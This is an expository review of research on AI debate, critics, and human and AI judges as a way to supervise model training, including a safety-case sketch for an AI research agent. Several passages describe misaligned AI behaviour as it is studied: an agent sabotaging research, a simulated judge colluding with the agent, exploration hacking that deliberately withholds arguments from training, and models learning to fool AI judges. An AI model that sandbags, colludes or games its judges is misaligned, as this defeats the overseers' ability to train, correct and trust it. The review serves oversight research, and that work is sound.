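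The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated the results if each side used whichever of several samples the judge liked best. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite solution reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

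This suggests that the critic may not need training. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary trials. Arcadia Alignment's method can select only from tricks the model already uses, while long training can develop new ones, so a fixed critic might work at first and fail later.

| Experiment | Who learned from verdicts | Tasks | Main question |
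|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Solver and critic | Harder mathematics | Does the judge stay accurate during training? |
| Wells and colleagues | Solver and critic | Easier mathematics | Does the solver become more accurate? |
| Elasky and colleagues | Nobody | Code and logic | Does a critic help the judge? |
| Arcadia Alignment | Nobody, but each side could use the judge's favourites | Code, logic and formal proofs | Does the chosen solution become more accurate? |

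In all four experiments, unlike in the debates about hidden stories, the judge could see the whole problem and the solver chose its own answer. The researchers could check the answers to all the tasks, and none of the judges were people.

### A critic or two assigned sides

Salerno and colleagues found that mock jurors were better at telling strong research from weak when a lawyer's questions exposed the weak study's flaws, which supports using a critic to oversee AI. But in the research Levett described, an opposing expert made jurors doubt valid and invalid testimony alike. A critic rewarded for every rejection could have the same effect.

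People may also trust an AI critic too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that gives them a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not on one that showed only search results and evidence. A critic should therefore probably point judges to something they can check, such as the line where a calculation goes wrong, before giving an opinion on the whole answer.

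The best evidence for assigning two debaters to opposite answers comes from experiments in which judges couldn't read the text being debated. In one of these, by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* extended this work to training debaters, again with assigned answers and hidden texts.

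The evidence against it comes from a larger study of people supervising AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some participants saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, participants who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one lie-detection test and 16% on a test about conversations.

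These participants didn't know which answer Claude preferred, so they weren't just deferring to it. They evidently found its wrong answer more convincing than the right one. No opponent challenged the reasons, though, so the study resembles double consultancy and doesn't show whether rebuttals would have helped. Assigning sides also has a drawback in training, because one debater has to practise defending falsehoods. Irving and colleagues' original game doesn't require this of anyone.

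### More judges, confidence and questions

Combining the answers of several independent judges improved accuracy when Carro and colleagues used votes and when Navajas and colleagues used estimates. But voting mainly cancels out random errors, which training can tolerate anyway. A bluff that fools nearly every judge will still win the vote, and the model will learn to use it. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge voted eight times on every solution, yet the solver still learned to exploit the judge when there was no critic.

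Combining different kinds of judge is more useful than adding more of the same kind. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but only 0.41 between human errors and a model's. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude on 65.3%. Someone who always chose correctly between the group's answer and Claude's when they disagreed would have been right on 78.0%.

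An obvious way to choose between a human's judgment and an AI's is to use confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Shi and colleagues tried this approach on 260 combinations of tasks, people, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the more accurate source alone.

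The rules failed because confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Claude's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters would be higher for the right one 64% of the time. Training could make confidence even less useful, because giving confident verdicts more weight rewards a model for making judges feel sure. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, although nobody had trained GPT-4 to have this effect.

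Letting the judge ask questions helped in Michael and colleagues' debate about Pashkov but made no overall difference to people's accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues also found that asking questions did not significantly help an AI judge. A developer could therefore let the judge ask questions only when it reports being confused.

### What a safety case assumes about judges

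A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, working in a data centre with no outside connection. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. Developers would use debate to train it to be honest, and they would have to defend four claims:

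1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Further training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the judge, which in the sketch is an AI model that simulates human judgement. Developers therefore have to show that people make few systematic errors and that the simulation rarely differs from them. The two kinds of error can add up. If people are systematically wrong on 5% of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 5%, the reward could be wrong on 10%, and training would teach the agent to exploit those errors.

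Developers could measure human errors by holding trial debates on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues accept that this would leave serious gaps. People who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well, they may have unnoticed biases, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The simulated judge might also misrepresent human opinion on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind today.

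Even a perfect judge could not guarantee the first claim, because a judge can only reward arguments that a model makes. A model might deliberately avoid certain winning arguments so that training never rewards them. For example, a critic might never mention one type of security flaw. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues say there is no robust way yet to rule it out.

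The fourth claim limits where developers could use the argument. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate makes ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent chooses those ten to do as much harm as possible. The data centre's isolation and regular resets are supposed to keep even that harm acceptable. The same error rate would be far too high for an agent that could do irreversible damage with one action.

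Three of the four researchers behind the sketch later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which raises a further problem. Debate breaks a claim into parts, but some parts still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The judge also has to combine the parts, which may not be independent.

Suppose ten research papers all suggest that a new model is safe. Each paper was certain to reach this result if the model is safe, and had a 50% chance of reaching it if the model is unsafe. If the papers are independent, a reader who started at even odds should think there is about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But suppose the papers all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten would suggest that the model is safe whether or not it is. The same reader should then think there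 is about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. A debate that checked each paper separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that AI researchers have tended to use them to justify a finished system when they deploy it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers instead use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues' proposal does include continued training during use, but a developer who followed this practice would also study the judges' weaknesses before choosing how to train the agent.

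### The case for studying human supervisors

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, make the UK AI Security Institute's case for this kind of study. Developers rely on human judgement when they choose training data, rate answers, audit models and oversee them at work, yet researchers have rarely examined how good that judgement is. The paper lists five bottlenecks:

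- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People disagree about values.
- They have limited attention and can review only so much.
- They find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Debate is mainly an answer to the last of these, and it could make the third worse, because a judge has more to read.

Psychologists already know a good deal about the first bottleneck. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) gives the examples of anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, and of irrelevant extra options that change which of two things people prefer. It says researchers have rarely studied these effects in people rating open-ended text, which is what many AI raters do.

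UK AISI's research agenda proposes experiments on whether raters do better with more time per answer, given that they would then rate fewer answers, and whether they ask the most informative questions. It also proposes human tests of two debate methods, prover-estimator debate and cross-examination. Cross-examination seemed to help in Barnes and Christiano's work, but newer human experiments have left it out.

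It also covers auditing. A person who checks an AI agent's actions for sabotage may see almost nothing but harmless ones, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure. Most debate experiments avoid this difficulty because the judge knows that one side is always wrong.

The agenda would be more useful for training if it also measured how accurate judges remain when debaters learn from their verdicts. Khan et al. and Carro et al. had people judge AI debaters, but neither group used the verdicts to train the debaters. Such experiments would be expensive, which is one reason developers use AI judges.

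### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

A training run with 100 rounds of 500 debates would need 50,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours of reading, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Kenton and colleagues think developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, their experiment, which used a weaker AI model as the judge, is reasonably close to what would happen. They acknowledge that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, and that people overseeing a much more capable AI might fail in different ways.

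That similarity is a problem if the judge is supposed to catch the debaters' mistakes. The correlations in Shi and colleagues' study suggest that one AI model is more likely than a person to share another model's errors. AI judges can also be easy to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges that reasoned before giving a verdict scored well by learning to write answers that fool AI judges. The same tricks worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used test that relies on an AI judge. A better score from a second AI judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

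*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people's ratings are a poor measure of good oversight, because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. But it also warns that the move to AI feedback makes human feedback even less likely to correct a model's mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, people were more accurate than the AI judge, whereas most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study did better than people because they already knew the facts. Neither result shows whether people or AI would be better at judging a question that is new to both.

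In Buhl and colleagues' compromise, an AI judge gives most of the verdicts and people check that it agrees with them. These checks are most useful when people catch errors that the AI misses, but help from an AI can make that less likely. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people who had not seen Claude's suggested answers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who had seen them. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own verdict before showing them the AI's, but have not yet tested whether people would then keep correcting the AI's errors.
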